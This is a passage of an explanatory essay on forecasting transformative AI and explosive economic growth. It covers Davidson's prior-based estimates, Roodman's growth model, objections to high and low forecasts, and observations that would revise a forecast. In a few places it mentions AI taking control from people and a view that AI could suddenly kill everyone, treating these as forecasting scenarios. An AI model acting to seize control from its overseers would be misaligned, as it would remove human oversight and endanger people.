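The top row uses a standard rule by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Davidson rejects it because he thinks nobody should have given AGI a 50% chance in 1956, and prefers values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. If he counts researchers' working years instead of calendar years, the 4% becomes 8%. Counting increases in computing power makes it 15%, because computing power was growing quickly. His combined estimate was 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

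A reader commenting on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of Davidson's method, objects that AI research had no clear-cut first trial, so the probability assigned to that trial is meaningless. The objection is fair, because that probability, 1 in 300, is a judgment that largely determines the answer. The method is still a useful check on very low forecasts. Sixty-four years of failure lower the yearly chance of AGI only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364, so they are weak evidence that AGI is far away.

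### How much the starting estimate matters

The same choice of unit affects forecasts of growth. World output has doubled about 15.5 times since 10,000 BCE, and growth has sharply accelerated twice, with farming and with industry. That is two accelerations in 12,000 years, or two in 15.5 doublings. At the recent pace, output would double almost four more times by 2100, so counting by doublings gives a much higher chance of another acceleration by then than counting by years.

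| Starting point | Event | By 2040 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists surveyed in 2018 | 30% growth | – | Far below 1% |
| Two accelerations in 12,000 years | A third begins | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Two accelerations in 15.5 doublings | A third begins | 9% | 40% |
| Davidson's adjustment of Roodman's model | 30% growth | Over 10% | Just over 50% |
| Roodman's model | 30% growth | About 35% | Over 90% |

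Davidson's adjustment starts from the actual growth rate, without assuming a return to 7%, and gives recent centuries more weight. The first row comes from a survey he cites, in which the experts' answers implied almost no chance of explosive growth. But the experts were shown data only for the twentieth century, were never asked about extreme outcomes, and rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10.

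Even strong evidence doesn't remove these differences among people who agree completely about AI's progress. Suppose recent AI progress is ten times more likely if a great acceleration is coming by 2040 than if it isn't. That multiplies the odds by ten, which raises a starting estimate of 0.2% to 2%, one of 9% to 50%, and one of 35% to 84%.

The forecast is easiest to defend if it uses both histories, weighted by the chance that AI can replace workers. For example, a forecaster might give a 40% chance that AI and robots can do most human work by the early 2030s and, if they can, a 30% chance that growth becomes explosive by 2040. If the chance of explosive growth is otherwise close to zero, the total is about 12%. Davidson reasoned similarly to reach about 30% by 2100. Erdil and Besiroglu describe that figure as conditional on advanced AI, but it already includes his estimate of about a 45%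 chance that AI able to do any remote job would exist by 2080. He also said that on another day he might have answered 15% or 60%.

### Objections to a high forecast

**It sounds like science fiction.** An accurate description of the modern economy would have sounded just as strange to a medieval farmer. Hanson makes this point about his own results, which he calls "fantastic". But vivid stories can make an unlikely chain of events feel probable. Second Thoughts imagines ten thousand robots landing on the asteroid Ceres in 2055 and multiplying to ten trillion by 2075. The arithmetic is right, and the story illustrates how machines could get around obstacles on Earth, but it doesn't make the forecast more probable. A forecaster should defend a plain claim, such as a tenfold rise in energy use, without relying on a story like this.

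**Nothing like it has ever happened.** People could have said the same about growth of 0.3% in 1400 or 3% in 1900, and both happened. The objection is stronger against forecasts of explosive growth soon. If growth were about to reach 30%, some large part of the economy should already be growing that fast. The economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs in American data up to 2014. Five of his seven tests showed no movement towards explosive growth, and the other two pointed to about 2100. Spending on AI chips has grown enormously since then, but small industries often grow quickly without changing the whole economy. Because of these tests, Davidson lowered his probability for the years before 2040 but left the one for 2050–2100 nearly unchanged.

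**Past predictions about AI were wrong.** Many were. Hanson's paper cites forecasts that a desktop computer would match the brain's raw computing power in the mid-2020s, and that computers could then replace most human labour, which they haven't yet done. Second Thoughts replies that large changes often come when something crosses a threshold. If each infected person passes a virus to 0.9 others, 1,000 cases shrink to about five after fifty rounds, but at 1.1 others they grow to more than 100,000. AI could similarly have little effect on economic growth until it learns new jobs faster than people do. However, forecasters can use a threshold to explain away any number of failures, so they should say what the threshold is and when they expect AI to cross it. Recent forecasts of what AI can do, by contrast, have mostly been too low.

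**Nobody can test the claim.** A forecast that names an event, a date and a probability mostly answers this objection. But some views are hard to test with economic data. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who mainly expects growth to stay at 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone. Ordinary growth can't count against that view, so anyone who holds it should give critics some other sign to check, such as how AI systems behave in tests or how much research they can do unaided.

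**The people who say it have something to gain.** Heads of AI companies attract investors by saying that AI will matter more than electricity or fire. That is a reason to discount their opinions, but not evidence that outsiders can check, such as a computer-verified proof. Some people without that incentive agree with them about the long run. Second Thoughts usually argues that AI's near-term effects are exaggerated, but still sees a strong case for level 10 within 50 years. The objection is strongest where only the companies have the data, as with Anthropic's estimate of how much of its own research Claude does.

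### Objections to a low forecast

A sceptic who gives level 10 a 3% chance by 2040 has to defend that forecast too. The most common objection is that sceptics assume AI will stop improving, but the economists' survey showed that many don't. Sceptics can point to weak links and slow construction instead.

Critics also point out that forecasters keep underestimating AI. The sceptic can reply that those errors were about capability, while forecasts of steady 2% growth have done well for decades. But capability is one of the steps to level 10. If a sceptic raises the chance that AI will match the best researchers from 40% to 80% and changes nothing else, their forecast for level 10 has to double from 3% to 6%. To keep it at 3%, the sceptic has to lower the probability of a later step, and should say which one and why.

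Critics can rightly object that the same caution would have missed the Industrial Revolution. Even Roodman's model, in which growth accelerates, would have put output in 1820 at the 95th percentile of its forecasts from 1700. In 1700, it was reasonable to assign a low probability to such a change in any particular decade, and that forecast would nearly always have been right. But it would have failed in the decades when the change came, so a low probability is easier to defend than one near zero.

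A forecast near zero requires great confidence. If AI has an 80% chance of matching the best researchers, a 0.1% chance of level 10 means that, once AI matches them, the chance of reaching level 10 is only about one in 800. Weak links might justify one in 20. To justify one in 800, the sceptic has to be almost sure that robots will keep performing poorly, that AI won't take control from people, and that every growth model predicting an explosion is wrong.

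### Naming a level before arguing about danger

Mowshowitz noticed that most serious arguments for why AI will turn out fine are really arguments that it won't reach level 10. He asks people who believe it won't to say they expect "about an 8.0" and whether they would worry if they expected 9 or more.

Suppose Ada puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2040 at 2% and Ben puts it at 20%. If they compare how likely they think each level is, they may find that Ada gives level 10 a 5% chance and Ben gives it 50%, but that they agree about safety, since both think level 10 would end badly 40% of the time. When they go through the steps, they find that Ada expects robots to remain clumsy until the 2040s, so they should argue about robots rather than safety.

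Two forecasters can also give the same final probability while disagreeing about the estimates behind it. Cleo and Ada both say 2%, but Cleo gives level 10 a 50% chance and thinks there is only a 4% chance it would end badly if it happens. She and Ada would want quite different policies.

The method has limits. Level 10 includes AI taking control from people, so some forecasters treat the danger as part of the level. Mowshowitz also accepts that AI at level 8 could be dangerous if it made some destructive technology available before anyone had a defence against it.

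Mowshowitz's list of more than thirty arguments against transformative AI is less helpful. He calls it a sincere attempt, but it mixes serious arguments with jokes and appeals to religion. The claim that intelligence "does not much matter" is a poor summary of the economists' case, which is that intelligence matters less when other essential tasks stay slow. The list has no clear version of weak links or slow adoption, the two best arguments for a low forecast. Mowshowitz also thinks the claim that people will insist on dealing with humans has been disproved, because people drop human oversight when it becomes inconvenient. But people who do that may still want a human nurse. One reader adds a serious argument that he left out, which is that transformative AI will come, but not this century.

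### What should change the forecast

A forecaster should write down in advance which observations would change the forecast, and by roughly how much. AI's results in mathematics changed Patel's mind, but people on most sides of the debate now expect more of them, so further results would be weaker evidence.

The speed of AI research is more informative. Cunningham and colleagues report that in August 2025, experts and superforecasters gave an 8–20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. They also report that the share of OpenAI's research computing used for internal AI coding rose 100-fold in six months. That figure measures how much researchers use AI, and their use can rise steeply without making research much faster.

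Two of the observations below are easy to misread. Scores on a test can stall because models already answer nearly everything correctly, so only tests with room for improvement count. Ordinary growth is weak evidence against a loss of human control, which might come with no economic warning. The revised probabilities are illustrations for someone who starts at 22% for level 10 by 2040, and each row is a separate update from 22%.

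| Observation | New forecast | Position it favours |
|---|---|---|
| World output grows at least 6% a year for two years, with no slump to recover from | 60% | Explosive growth |
| AI does most office work, but five years later world growth is still near 3% | 12% | Capable AI, slow growth |
| Outside evaluators find AI progress running at three times its 2025 pace for a full year | 40% | AI goes far beyond people |
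| AI does nearly all the research at a leading company, but progress doesn't speed up | 13% | Capable AI, slow growth |
| Production of general-purpose robots doubles three years in a row, and buyers use them for ordinary paid work | 45% | Explosive growth |
| In 2032 robots still can't do household or building work at human speed | 10% | Capable AI, slow growth |
| The best scores on hard tests stay flat for two years while computing power keeps growing | 8% | Progress levels off |
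| AI sets another record in mathematics | 22–23% | Any position except levelling off |
| The United States and China agree to strict limits on AI and enforce them | 7% | None, because the limits would hold back AI under any of them |
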